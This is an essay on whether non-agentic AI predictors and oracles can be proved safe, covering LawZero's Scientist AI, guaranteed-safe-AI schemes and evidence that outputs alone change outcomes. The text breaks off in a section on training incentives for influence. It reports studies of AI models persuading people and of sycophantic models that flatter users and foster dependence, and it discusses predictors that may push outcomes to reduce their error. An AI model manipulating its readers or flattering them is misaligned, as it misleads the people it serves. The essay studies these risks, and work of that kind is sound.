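# Can a non-agentic AI system be proved safe? Guarantees for fixed predictors and oracles, and what their outputs can do

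## What a non-agentic AI system is and what a safety proof must state

Non-agentic AI systems only make predictions or answer questions. A weather model takes today's measurements and returns a 70 per cent chance of rain. A hospital's risk score takes a patient's blood results and returns the chance of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A question-answering model takes a statement such as "this bridge will carry forty tonnes" and returns the probability that it is true. AI safety researchers study such systems partly because they might offer much of the benefit of a very capable machine without the power to act. It should also be easier to prove things about a program that only answers, and never changes, than about one that sends emails and runs code.

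All three examples are predictors, systems that take a question and return a probability or forecast. An oracle is a predictor, possibly a very capable one, that affects the world only through the answers people read. An agent is a system that selects its outputs because of the outcomes they will bring about, as a chess engine picks a move because it leads towards checkmate. A static system keeps no memory between questions, and its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) do not change in use. The sepsis score is static if the hospital installs it once and it scores each patient afresh. A chatbot that stores notes on its users is not static, even if its weights never change. The term applies only to a single version of a system, so if the hospital retrains the score next year on records that the old score's alarms helped to shape, the result is a new system and needs a new proof.

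In the safety literature, "oracle" mostly means a superintelligent system that answers questions. Sarma and Hay (2017), in *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, apply the word to any component that a larger system queries for one kind of task, such as a computer algebra program that computes integrals. They point out that a flawed component can still become dangerous inside a more general system.

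In the classic analysis, *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) concluded that an AI confined to answering questions might be safer than an unrestricted one but would still be potentially dangerous. Since 2025 LawZero, a research organisation founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has been developing Scientist AI, a design for a highly capable predictor with no goals of its own. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, which Bengio, Richardson and colleagues published in July 2026, is now the main attempt to prove such a system safe.

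### Agency as a matter of degree

The distinction between predictor and agent is less clear in practice than in a definition. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a non-technical overview of the LawZero design, splits agency into affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence, and a system can have more or less of each. Affordances are the actions available to the system. A scale can only display a weight, a chess robot can move pieces, and a language model with internet access can send emails, query databases and execute code. Intelligence covers learning, memory and the ability to draw inferences.

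On their account, a system is goal-directed when it breaks an existing symmetry by favouring one outcome over another with all else equal. A chess engine is goal-directed because it favours winning over losing. A classifier that learns by log likelihood (a scoring method explained below) has no such preference, because its objective follows from making observations. Doubling the weight on one of its classes gives it a preference. If that class has a true probability of 30 per cent, the classifier then does best in training by reporting 0.6/1.3, or about 46 per cent.

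That classifier fails LawZero's test of neutrality, but it is hardly an agent in the sense given above. It overstates one class regardless of what happens afterwards, and its training doesn't take into account what readers do with the number. Bias alone in a predictor's outputs is therefore poor evidence that those outputs serve a goal.

Language models are harder to classify. Fornasiere and colleagues regard a model of human text as free of goals, relative to the text it learned from. But developers can easily supply goals through instruction tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward), or a scaffold, the ordinary code that queries a predictor and selects which outputs to release. Even plain sampling of text, in a context that sets up a goal, often produces agent-like behaviour, because the model learned from text written by people, who are agents. Inspecting the network alone isn't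 enough to determine whether the whole system is an agent, a point that recurs in the old debate about "tool AI".

Fornasiere and colleagues argue that removing any one ingredient substantially reduces the risk. A clever, goal-directed system with no affordances cannot affect the world, and a clever system with vast affordances but no goals has no reason to use them in any particular direction. This is plausible design advice, but a proof cannot use it yet. An oracle's only affordance is to show text to a reader, which is a large affordance if the reader runs a central bank. A system with no reason to push towards harm may also do so by accident, so the absence of goals does not give a number for the risk. Bengio and colleagues in effect concede this, since they define a dangerous predictor by the harm its deployment would cause, without reference to its degree of agency.

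### Influence, choice and harm

Arguments about oracles often conflate three questions that can have different answers in ordinary cases: whether the outputs can change outcomes, whether anything leads the system to choose outputs for that effect, and whether anyone can bound the resulting harm.

A hurricane forecast doesn't affect the hurricane, but it can lead people to evacuate, and some of them may have traffic accidents on the way. The model behind the forecast solves equations about the atmosphere, and no term in those equations depends on who evacuates. A forecast that a particular bank will fail can also affect the outcome it predicts, because depositors who read it may withdraw their money and cause the failure. Such forecasts are called performative predictions, meaning that publishing them changes the probability of the event they predict. Depositors can lose their savings this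 way even if the forecaster had no stake in the bank. By contrast, a chess engine on a disconnected computer chooses every move for its effect on the game but harms nobody outside it.

LawZero's argument concentrates on how a predictor chooses its outputs. Bengio and colleagues distinguish honestly predicting what agents will do, and what actions will cause, from being an agent that shapes its predictions to influence events. A predictor can forecast that a swindler will lie, or that its own published answer will start a bank run, without aiming at either. They call a predictor "honest" when it is calibrated, fair and non-strategic, meaning that its starting assumptions, model type and data determine its outputs, regardless of whether the consequences are desirable. An honest predictor can still be wrong. They call it "disinterested" when its makers have given it no stake in which outcomes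 its predictions bring about. Both terms concern how the predictor chooses its outputs, so a predictor could meet both definitions and still cause a bank run by publishing its forecast.

Older proposals mostly tried to limit the system's influence. Sarma and Hay list physical containment, restricting the system to yes-or-no answers, running it in a simulated world, and resetting it after each question so that it cannot build up a manipulation over many conversations. A static system is reset by construction, which rules out any plan that depends on its own memory. But its readers still remember earlier answers and can carry them into later questions.

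### The probability that a proof needs

Nearly every argument about safe predictors rests on Bayes' rule, scoring rules and the difference between seeing and setting a value.

Suppose 2 per cent of the patients on a ward will develop sepsis. This is the prior, the probability before seeing the evidence. A blood test is positive for 90 per cent of the patients who will develop sepsis and 10 per cent of those who won't. Among 1,000 patients, 18 of the 20 who will develop sepsis test positive, as do 98 of the other 980. A positive result therefore raises a patient's probability of sepsis to 18 in 116, or about 16 per cent, which is the posterior. A second positive result raises it to 62 per cent if the two tests' errors are independent. In general, the posterior of a hypothesis is proportional to its prior times the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis.

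In Scientist AI, the hypotheses are statements in natural language and the evidence is an entire training dataset. Bengio and colleagues write P₀ for the prior, Dₙ for the dataset of n examples, and Pₙ for the posterior, which the predictor learns to approximate. In their safety argument, they measure harm using Pₙ, which may not match how the world works. If the prior gives a hazard a probability of exactly zero, the posterior probability will also be zero, whatever the data. The posterior probability can also be low because the dataset contains little evidence about the hazard. Bengio and colleagues state that their theorems do not settle whether Pₙ reflects the relevant dangers.

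Training needs a way to compare forecasts. The quadratic score, or Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to what happened. Training by log likelihood uses this score. Lower is better for both. For an event with a true probability of 70 per cent, the average scores are as follows.

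| Forecast | Average quadratic score | Average logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.76 |

Both scoring rules are proper, meaning that the true probability gets the best score on average, so forecasters can expect to score best by reporting what they believe. The rules differ in how heavily they penalize confident mistakes. If a forecast gives an event a 0.1 per cent chance and the event happens, the penalty is almost 1 under the quadratic rule, where the maximum is 1, and 6.9 under the logarithmic rule, which has no maximum.

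Properness assumes that the forecast does not affect the event's probability, and this assumption matters a great deal for oracles. If the event has probability q and the forecast is p, the average quadratic score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecast affects only the first term, so p = q gives the lowest, and best, score. But if publishing p changes q, the second term changes too, and the honest forecast may not score best.

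Finally, suppose that 10 per cent of patients on a ward are severely ill and a risk score raises an alarm for exactly those patients. The alarm summons a specialist team, which cuts the death rate among the severely ill from 45 to 30 per cent. The other patients die at a rate of 2 per cent with or without an alarm. In the records, 30 per cent of patients with an alarm died, against 2 per cent of the rest. If the hospital instead set the alarm by hand, the overall death rate would be 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 2% = 4.8 per cent with the alarm on for everyone, and 0.1 × 45% + 0.9 × 2% = 6.3 per cent with it off for everyone. The alarm saves lives, even though patients who have one die fifteen times as often as those who don't.

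The notation do() marks this difference. P(death | alarm) is the 30 per cent in the records, and P(death | do(alarm)) is the 4.8 per cent that follows from setting the alarm. A proof about an oracle needs the second kind of probability because releasing an answer, like setting the alarm, is an action in the world. Bengio and colleagues therefore treat each released answer as an intervention, and compare the predicted harm from releasing it with the predicted harm from withholding it.

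### The parts of a guarantee

A safety guarantee is a proved statement that, under listed assumptions, a named harm does not occur or occurs with at most a stated probability. For the sepsis score, it might state that version 3, with its alarm set at 20 per cent, causes at most one extra death per 10,000 admissions compared with having no score, on wards where nurses respond within ten minutes and the patients resemble last year's. This statement specifies the system, the assumptions about the world, the harm, the bound and the baseline for comparison. If the hospital moves the alarm to 30 per cent, the guarantee no longer applies.

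*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out the best-known general scheme, which has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier shows that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, and produces a proof or numerical bound that others can audit. Under the paper's definition, the specification should encode society's criteria for risk, ideally after collective deliberation, and the world model should cover every future effect relevant to the specification, erring towards including too much where feasible.

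A safety proof needs a world model because without one it can cover only the system's inputs and outputs. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, notes that this is enough for some properties, such as robustness to malicious changes in the input, but not for any kind of physical safety. One could prove that the sepsis score is always between 0 and 1, or that changing a patient's name never changes it, without learning anything about whether patients live. For an oracle, the world model must include the people who read its answers.

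Readers are hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that any model of human behaviour could be both highly accurate and open to inspection. They suggest specifying a set of possible behaviours for each person, with no probabilities attached, and requiring the proof to hold for all of them. For an oracle, the guarantee then depends heavily on which behaviours the set includes. No useful bound can be proved if the set includes a reader who would put any forecast to destructive use, but if it excludes depositors who panic, the proof does not cover bank runs.

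The risk of error in the world model also accumulates. Dalrymple and colleagues observe that if the model has at most a chance ε of being wrong at each step, a proof covering n steps supports a real-world probability of success of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a year of daily forecasts with a daily error chance of 0.1 per cent, this lower bound is 69 per cent. Raising it to 99 per cent would require a daily error chance below about one in 36,000.

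Critics may reply that the world is too complex for any such model. Dalrymple and colleagues answer, I think rightly, that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, which a model at least makes explicit. They add that if AI systems can plan well enough to be a serious danger, then sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This argument is less convincing for predictors, which can cause harm without planning, as the bank forecast did. Even if a trained network contains an accurate model, people may not be able to audit it.

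The scheme grades each component on a scale, which gives anyone judging a proposed proof a quick way to locate it.

| Component | Bottom of the scale | Partway up | Top of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data | 3: causal models that human experts have fully audited | No model needed; the specification holds in every possible world |
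| Specification (0–7) | None | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties | Everything humans might want, in all contexts |
| Verifier (0–10) | No quantitative guarantee | 5: automated search for bad inputs that also examines internal states | A sound bound with a proof short enough for people to check |

They think strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or higher, well above ordinary testing. In their example, an autonomous vehicle drives a million miles without intervention, which is limited evidence for the conclusion that it fails less than once per million miles. A vehicle that failed exactly that often on average would still complete a million miles without a failure 37 per cent of the time. The conclusion would also no longer hold if other drivers got used to such vehicles and began to drive more aggressively around them.

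The worked examples that Dalrymple and colleagues offer vary in how precise they are. For translating a program from one language to another, the specification is that the two programs behave equivalently and that the new one lacks certain classes of security flaw. The world model lists the permitted inputs and what an attacker can do, so a verifier would have enough to work with. For a medical diagnosis system, the specification is precise diagnoses and effective treatment recommendations, and the world model is "a model of the human body". Nobody has done the work needed to spell these out, and most of what people would want from an oracle looks more like medical diagnosis than program translation.

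LawZero's proof has the same parts, but its scope is narrow. It covers a single predictor behind a guardrail, a check that withholds an answer when the answer's predicted contribution to a named harm is too large. It assumes, among other things, that training never rewards a predictor for what its answers cause and that nobody has rigged the prior or the data. The harm must be one that only many coordinated errors, or very large ones, could cause. Bengio and colleagues exclude honest mistakes from too little data or computing power, deliberate misuse, and deployments in which several predictors interact. The proof bounds the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, not the chance of a disaster in a given year.

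### The ARIA programme in 2026

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has backed its Safeguarded AI programme with £59m. The programme began as an attempt to carry out the full scheme. Dalrymple's 2024 plan proposed a "gatekeeper", in which frontier AI models would help experts write the world model and the specification, search for proofs that an autonomous system met them, and let the system operate only within those limits. A successful demonstration was meant to build a consensus that this approach to safe AI was workable.

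The plan has since changed a good deal. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), Dalrymple explained why the programme had dropped its machine-learning strand. General models were improving faster than expected and would probably acquire the needed skills anyway, and the selection for the strand's next phase would probably have produced no winner. In *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann, the new programme director, set out the revised thesis. The £18m intended for machine learning has gone to tools that AI agents can use to write and check formal proofs. Ammann judges that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. The tooling work is fully funded, and the programme ends in late 2027. Some of the older ambition survives among the theory projects.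 ARIA's *Funded projects* lists several of them as closed, but lists one at Oxford, on the formal certification of AI agents in the world, as still active.

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for proposals, shows the new direction most clearly. It offers £20m for three to six teams to build security software with machine-checked proofs, and for one further team to attack the results in eight-week rounds. The reason to expect progress is that verification is starting to take less human labour. Verifying seL4, a small operating-system kernel of 9,300 lines, took about 27 person-years. On a 2025 benchmark by Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues, which the call cites, off-the-shelf language models produced verified programs from specifications alone in 82 per cent of tasks in one proof language and 27 per cent in another.

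ARIA wants the attacking team because a correct proof can still fail in use. The specification may be incomplete, the threat model may omit real attacks, or a component assumed to work correctly may not. A guarantee about a predictor can fail in the same ways. ARIA also limits its claims to attacks that send bits through wires, and excludes social engineering, which works by persuading people. An oracle can affect the world only by that excluded route, because its answers do nothing until somebody reads them.

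## Measuring how far outputs alone change outcomes

A system that only produces outputs can still change what happens to people. An organisation may base a decision on the output, as when a hospital treats only patients who score above a cut-off. Readers may change what they believe or do, as voters might after seeing an election forecast. An effect too small to notice in one reader can matter when millions of people see the same output. Researchers have measured several of these effects, and their sizes vary widely. A dropout score that Wisconsin's schools received for about a decade may have made no difference to graduation, while a nine-minute conversation with a language model moved people's political opinions by about ten points on a 100-point scale.

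### Accurate scores and worse survival

Doctors sometimes reserve a scarce or burdensome treatment for patients with a good outlook, which a prediction model can estimate. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues showed in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025) that using such a model can lead to earlier deaths even when its predictions are accurate. In their leading example, a cancer centre gives palliative radiotherapy to all its end-stage patients and wants to spare some of them the side effects. It uses its records to build a model that predicts six-month survival from the tumour's growth rate, then treats only the patients with the best forecasts. Patients with fast-growing tumours lose the treatment because they die sooner, even though they were the ones it was helping, since fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy.

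As an invented example, suppose the centre sees 1,000 such patients a year, half with slow-growing tumours and half with fast-growing ones. In the slow group, 80 per cent survive six months with or without radiotherapy. In the fast group, 30 per cent survive six months with it and 10 per cent without. The model learns from the old records to forecast 80 per cent survival for the slow group and 30 per cent for the fast group, and the centre now gives radiotherapy only to patients whose forecast is above 50 per cent.

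| | Before release (everyone treated) | After release (only slow-growing tumours treated) |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors among 500 with slow-growing tumours | 400 | 400 |
| Survivors among 500 with fast-growing tumours | 150 | 50 |
| Overall survival | 55% | 45% |
| Patients the model classifies correctly | 75% | 85% |
| AUC | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Average quadratic score (lower is better) | 0.185 | 0.145 |

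The AUC, a standard measure of discrimination (how well a model separates the two outcomes), is the chance that the model ranks a random survivor above a random patient who died, with ties counting as half. After release, 100 more patients a year die within six months, yet all three measures of accuracy improve. They improve because the model had predicted that patients in the fast group were likely to die, and the new rule made more of them die. Even the quadratic score improves, although it is a proper scoring rule, because an outcome with a 10 per cent chance is easier to forecast than one with a 30 per cent chance.

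Calibration is the warning sign here. A model is calibrated if, for example, 30 per cent of patients survive when it forecasts a 30 per cent chance of survival. After release, only 10 per cent of those patients survive, so the model is no longer calibrated. Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that a model that fits the historical records stays calibrated after release only if, for every group of patients, either the treatment stays the same or the change in treatment has no effect on the outcome. Such a model is useless for choosing treatments. The result follows because the change in each group's survival rate equals the change in treatment multiplied by the effect of treatment. A model that is calibrated both before and after release gives the group the same forecast throughout, so the survival rate cannot have changed, and one of the two factors must be zero.

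Continued calibration after a model's release indicates that the release had no effect, good or bad, though hospitals tend to take it as a sign that all is well. Lost calibration indicates that something changed, but not whether the change was for the better.

Retraining can hide the harm completely. If the centre retrains the model on the new records, the new version forecasts 10 per cent survival for fast-growing tumours, the centre keeps withholding treatment, and 10 per cent survive. The new version is calibrated before and after its release. The theorem correctly implies that this release changed nothing, because the 100 extra deaths a year are already in the baseline. A judge should therefore ask for a comparison with using no model, as well as with the previous version.

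Discrimination can show the direction of the change, but only to someone who knows what doctors did before. Van Amsterdam and colleagues worked out the cases.

| Rule after release | Treatment before release | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat patients with a good forecast | Everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Treat patients with a good forecast | No one | Beneficial | Harmful |
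| Treat high-risk patients | Everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Treat high-risk patients | No one | Harmful | Beneficial |

The radiotherapy example belongs in the first row, and the earlier example of an alarm that calls a specialist team belongs in the last. The alarm's AUC falls from 0.83 to 0.78 because the team saves some of the patients the alarm marked as likely to die. If a hospital withdrew the alarm because its accuracy had declined, more such patients would die.

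The table holds only when the model uses a single yes-or-no feature, doctors previously treated everyone or no one, and the mix of patients stays the same. The researchers recommend using it to work out afterwards whether a badly evaluated model did harm, not to evaluate new models. Their study consists of proofs and simulations, with no patient data. In the simulations, some models did harm at ordinary treatment effect sizes, sometimes while AUC rose by more than 0.1. The study therefore shows that accuracy cannot rule out harm, but it doesn't show how often this kind of harm happens in hospitals.

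### The Wisconsin dropout scores

A good forecast can also have little measurable effect. From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department ran the Dropout Early Warning System, which used more than 40 facts about each middle-school student to estimate the chance of finishing high school on time. Twice a year, schools received a list of names marked green for low risk, yellow for moderate and red for high, according to Route Fifty's *Takeaways from our investigation into Wisconsin's racially inequitable dropout algorithm* (2023).

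Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, studied about 215,000 students whose graduation outcomes they could check. The risk labels predicted graduation well. Nearly 97 per cent of students labelled low risk graduated on time, compared with 83 per cent at moderate risk and fewer than 70 per cent at high risk. The AUC was 0.80.

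To test whether the labels had any effect, they used a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases just on either side of an arbitrary cut-off. The system gave a student the high-risk (red) label if the estimated chance of graduating, plus a margin of about 0.03, fell below 0.785. Students just below and just above that line are nearly alike except for the label, so a jump in graduation rates at the line estimates the label's effect. If schools gave extra help to the students marked red, those students should have graduated more often than similar students marked yellow.

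The estimated gain was 4.8 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval −2.0 to 11.6). For the step from low to moderate risk it was 2.2 points (−2.7 to 7.1). Both intervals include zero, but this doesn't show that the scores had no effect. Both also include a gain of 5 points, which would match the gap between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. For a safety claim, the lower end of the interval matters most. These data could not support a guarantee that the red label lowers on-time graduation by at most 1 percentage point, because they are consistent with a loss of 2 points.

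The design also does not measure effects on students far from the cut-off, or whether having the system changed how schools treated all students. Randomising whole schools can test for the second effect. Perdomo and colleagues describe a federal trial that did so with 73 schools and roughly 38,000 students. After a year, schools with an early warning system had slightly less chronic absence and no detectable difference in suspensions or low grades. One year was too short to observe graduation.

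A likely reason for the weak effect is how schools responded to the labels. The department recommended that schools start with students marked red but didn't require it. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that schools had no prescriptive guidance on how to act on the scores, and that nobody systematically recorded what they did. Counsellors may have ignored the labels, or they may have acted on them with help that didn't work. The data don't show which happened, but a more persuasive score would be more likely to change outcomes if counsellors had ignored the labels.

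The case also shows the limits of calibration as evidence. The scores badly understated students' chances of graduating. White students who graduated at a rate of 80 per cent had scores of around 0.35, and non-White students with the same graduation rate had scores nearer 0.6. The 45-point gap for White students could mean that the warnings helped many students graduate, but it is far larger than any effect measured at the cut-off, so an error in the model is the more likely explanation. Either cause would produce the same miscalibration, so telling them apart requires a comparison with students whose scores stayed hidden.

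### Election forecasts and turnout

No rule connects an election forecast to a vote, so a forecast can affect voting only by influencing the people who read it. In *Projecting Confidence*, Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020) tested whether forecasts that give a candidate's chance of winning make people less likely to vote.

In the first experiment, 4,151 Americans saw a projection for an invented Senate race. Some saw the candidate's expected vote share, some the chance of winning, and some both. The two numbers gave essentially the same information, since with typical polling error a 55 per cent vote share corresponds to an 87 per cent chance of winning. People who saw the 55 per cent vote share expected the candidate to get 56.5 per cent of the vote. Those who saw the 87 per cent chance of winning expected a landslide, with the candidate getting 64.6 per cent.

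Stated intentions to vote hardly changed, so the second experiment put money at stake. In each of five rounds, 1,171 participants joined one of two teams and could pay $1 to vote for it. They gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it lost. Before deciding, they saw a forecast that the experimenters had set at random. Voting fell by 3.4 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 1.8 to 5.1) when the forecast chance of winning was 20 points from 50 per cent, and by 6.9 per cent (3.6 to 10.2) when it was 40 points away. The projected vote share had no detectable effect.

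Because the forecasts were random, they caused the drop within the game. It is much less certain that forecasts reduce turnout in real elections. A dollar in an online game is a poor stand-in for queuing at a polling station, and real voters also have a sense of civic duty. The evidence from real elections is correlational. Americans who expect one candidate to win "by quite a bit" are about 2.5 per cent less likely to vote than those who expect a close race, but this might be because people who pay little attention to politics both misjudge the race and stay at home.

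An error on election night in 2018 provides rare evidence from outside the laboratory of how a forecast may affect outcomes. FiveThirtyEight's live forecast drew biased conclusions from partial counts and briefly put the Republicans' chance of keeping the House of Representatives at 60 per cent. Odds on a betting market moved above even, and yields on US government bonds rose by two to four hundredths of a percentage point before falling back. The forecast was wrong, so these movements cannot have been a response to a real Republican lead, but traders could see the same partial counts and may have made the same mistake without the forecast.

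Small effects matter in an election if they fall unevenly on the two sides. Suppose two candidates have 500,000 likely voters each, and a lopsided forecast lowers turnout by 3 points among those who see it. If one in five of the leader's supporters see it and one in ten of the rival's, the leader loses 3,000 votes and the rival 1,500, a net loss of about 0.15 per cent of the vote. If both sides saw it equally often, turnout would fall but the margin would stay the same. Westwood and colleagues point out that Hillary Clinton lost Michigan by 0.2 per cent in 2016, and that audiences for these forecasts leaned left.

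The difference between the two formats may be the most useful result for a guarantee about a predictor. The vote share and the chance of winning came from the same polls, but only one of them kept people from voting. A proof that covers only the number a system computes, and not how a website displays it, would miss that difference.

### Conversations with language models

The largest experiments on readers test language models used for persuasion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), later published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with a position on a 100-point scale, and the experimenters compared their ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

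Talking with GPT-4o changed people's opinions by 2.9 points more than reading a 200-word message by the same model, a 41 per cent larger effect. This implies that the message changed opinions by about 7 points and the conversation by about 10. The message is the closer comparison for an oracle that gives a single answer. A month later, 36 to 42 per cent of the conversation's effect remained.

Newer models have beaten skilled people at the same task. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared six models with ordinary people, professional canvassers and elite debaters, including four world champions, in experiments with 18,978 conversations. The models moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours.

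The models' advantage seems to come from the volume of text. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the experimenters limited the models to human length and speed, the models did no better than debaters who had extra coaching. This result only partly supports some old proposals for safe oracles that rely on a narrow output channel, because the limited models still moved opinions by roughly 10 points.

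Most of the change had faded when the experimenters contacted participants again after five to ten months. The models' effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

How much a model changes people's opinions is also a poor guide to how much it changes what they do. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, measured both effects in 14,779 people. Conversations with a model raised the share who signed a real petition, with name and email address, by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. Across versions of the model, the correlation between changing opinions and producing signatures was close to zero in the first experiment (0.05) and weak in the second (0.18). Supplying facts worked best for changing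 opinions and worst for getting signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while signatures came mainly from people who already did. So if the harm named in a guarantee is something readers might do, testing what they believe afterwards gives only weak evidence about whether they will do it.

The effect on donations was also large at first and then faded. In the comparison with experts, one model persuaded people to give Save the Children a share of a £1 bonus that was 21 percentage points larger than the control group's, while professional canvassers raised the share by 7 points. When participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the model nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on donations.

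These trials have a strong design. The experimenters randomly assigned participants to conversations, and the control group's neutral conversation stands in for withholding the output. But the participants were paid for their attention, and the actions required little of them. Most importantly, the experimenters told the models to persuade. The results therefore show what text meant to persuade can do, but they do not measure what an honest oracle's answers would do.

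Two findings probably still apply to honest oracles. The best way to change opinions was to supply many factual claims, which oracles do routinely. Readers also could hardly tell true claims from false ones. In the comparison with experts, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and how strongly readers felt the persuader had made things up. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, so an oracle's honest mistakes may influence its readers as much as its correct answers do.

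Flattering answers can influence readers without arguing for any political position. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025; published in *Science* in 2026) compared sycophantic models, which side with the user, with models that do not. People who got advice from a sycophantic model about a conflict with another person were less willing to take steps to repair it. They also trusted the model more, rated its answers more highly and were more likely to say they would use it again. The sycophantic answers mentioned the other person and that person's point of view less often, which may explain part of the effect. The experiment measured willingness, and the petition results are a reason not to assume that behaviour would also change. But a company that tracked only user ratings would see an improvement, much as the cancer centre saw its AUC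 rise.

### Effects without aims

None of these effects is evidence that the system had an aim of its own. The radiotherapy model amounts to two numbers, 80 per cent and 30 per cent, and its training did not account for what doctors would do with them. In the persuasion trials, the aim came from the experimenters' instructions.

For some conversations in the 2025 persuasion study, the experimenters added a second model that read at least twelve candidate replies and picked the one it predicted would change the reader's mind most. This selection step makes the combination an agent, and it raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to about 9. Someone who saw only the readers' opinions before and after the conversations could not have told which version included the step. Both versions had instructions to persuade, so the 6-point figure doesn't estimate the effect of a system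 with no aim.

A small effect does not show that a system has no aim, because the system may have one and be bad at pursuing it. Determining whether a system has an aim requires examining how it chooses its outputs and what its training rewarded.

### Comparing release with withholding

Anyone judging a claim about a predictor's effects can start by tracing the path from its output to the harm, including every rule and reader along the way. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* gives four conditions for a prediction to fulfil itself: people must find it credible, they must use it, the system around them must be sensitive to how they use it, and the predicted outcome must then come about. In Wisconsin, over two-thirds of districts logged in regularly, so many schools at least looked at the scores, but the records don't show whether anyone then acted on them.

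The same paper distinguishes predictions that change the outcome from those that change only how it comes about. For example, a patient who would have died of the illness may instead die because doctors read the forecast and stopped treatment. The death count is the same either way, so detecting the difference requires recording treatments as well as outcomes.

The next step is to compare outcomes when the system's operators release its output with outcomes when they withhold it. LawZero's guardrail uses the same comparison, but its predictor estimates both outcomes, whereas the aim here is to measure them. Withholding needs a precise definition because it could mean providing no score, relying on a doctor's unaided judgement or using last year's version of the model. The retrained radiotherapy model appears harmless compared with last year's version, but it leads to 100 more deaths a year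 than using no model.

Randomisation gives the most reliable comparison. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster randomised trial, in which chance decides which doctors or other caregivers can see the model's forecasts. Randomising individual patients works less well because a doctor who sees forecasts for some patients may start to treat the others differently too. The main outcome should be deaths, or whatever harm the guarantee covers, with accuracy as a secondary measure. In the radiotherapy example, with 500 patients in each group, the expected number of survivors is 275 without the model and 225 with it.

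Comparing outcomes before and after release is cheaper but gives much weaker evidence. Survival may improve because a new drug arrived in the same year, or get worse because the hospital began to admit sicker patients. A cut-off like Wisconsin's gives better evidence, as long as the question concerns people near it.

Strict rules can also prevent doctors from gathering the evidence needed to check them. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical model for allocating ECMO, a treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Doctors offer it only to patients with at least a 10 per cent chance of survival, and the model puts certain stem-cell transplant patients below that. ECMO technology then improves enough to help them, but nobody finds out, because no such patient receives it. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* proposes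 giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, and using cases in which doctors treated patients despite a poor forecast. These cases help, but the doctors may have treated those patients because they looked more likely to survive than the model predicted. Treating a small random share of the excluded group would avoid that bias, if an ethics committee allowed it.

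Even a perfectly run trial would have to be impractically large to confirm a very small bound. The illustrative guarantee for the sepsis score allowed at most one extra death per 10,000 admissions. Suppose about 5 per cent of patients die and the score makes no difference. A trial would then need about 26 million admissions in each arm to have an even chance of ruling out a larger harm at the usual 95 per cent level. Ruling out one extra death per 100 admissions would take about 2,600 in each arm. Randomising whole wards raises both figures, because patients on the same ward tend to have similar outcomes. A trial can therefore detect a large harm, or test an assumption such as nurses responding within ten minutes, but a bound as tight as one in 10,000 has to rest mainly on the proof and its world model.

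Randomisation also assumes that showing an output to one person does not affect the others. This is roughly true of a petition or a treatment decision, but not of a forecast that a bank will fail, because depositors who never saw it still lose their savings when others withdraw theirs. The remedy is to randomise larger units, such as whole towns with separate banks, but when a central bank reads a forecast, there is no second economy to serve as a control. The judge then has to use a world model to estimate what would have happened if the forecast had been withheld, and no trial can check that estimate directly.

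## Checking whether training rewards influence over outcomes

Training a predictor to reduce its error can reward influence over outcomes if the correct answers depend on what people do after reading its predictions. The predictor can then reduce its error either by forecasting the outcome better or by pushing the outcome towards something easier to forecast. The old argument that a predictor has no incentive to manipulate anyone, because training only reduces its error, holds if the correct answers exist before the predictor gives its own.

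### Labels from before and after the answer

A label is the correct answer that training compares with the predictor's answer. If a hospital trains a sepsis score on last year's records, the labels are already in the files, so the new score's outputs cannot change who fell ill. If a firm trains a share-price forecaster on the price a week after each forecast, and traders read the forecasts, the labels partly depend on the outputs.

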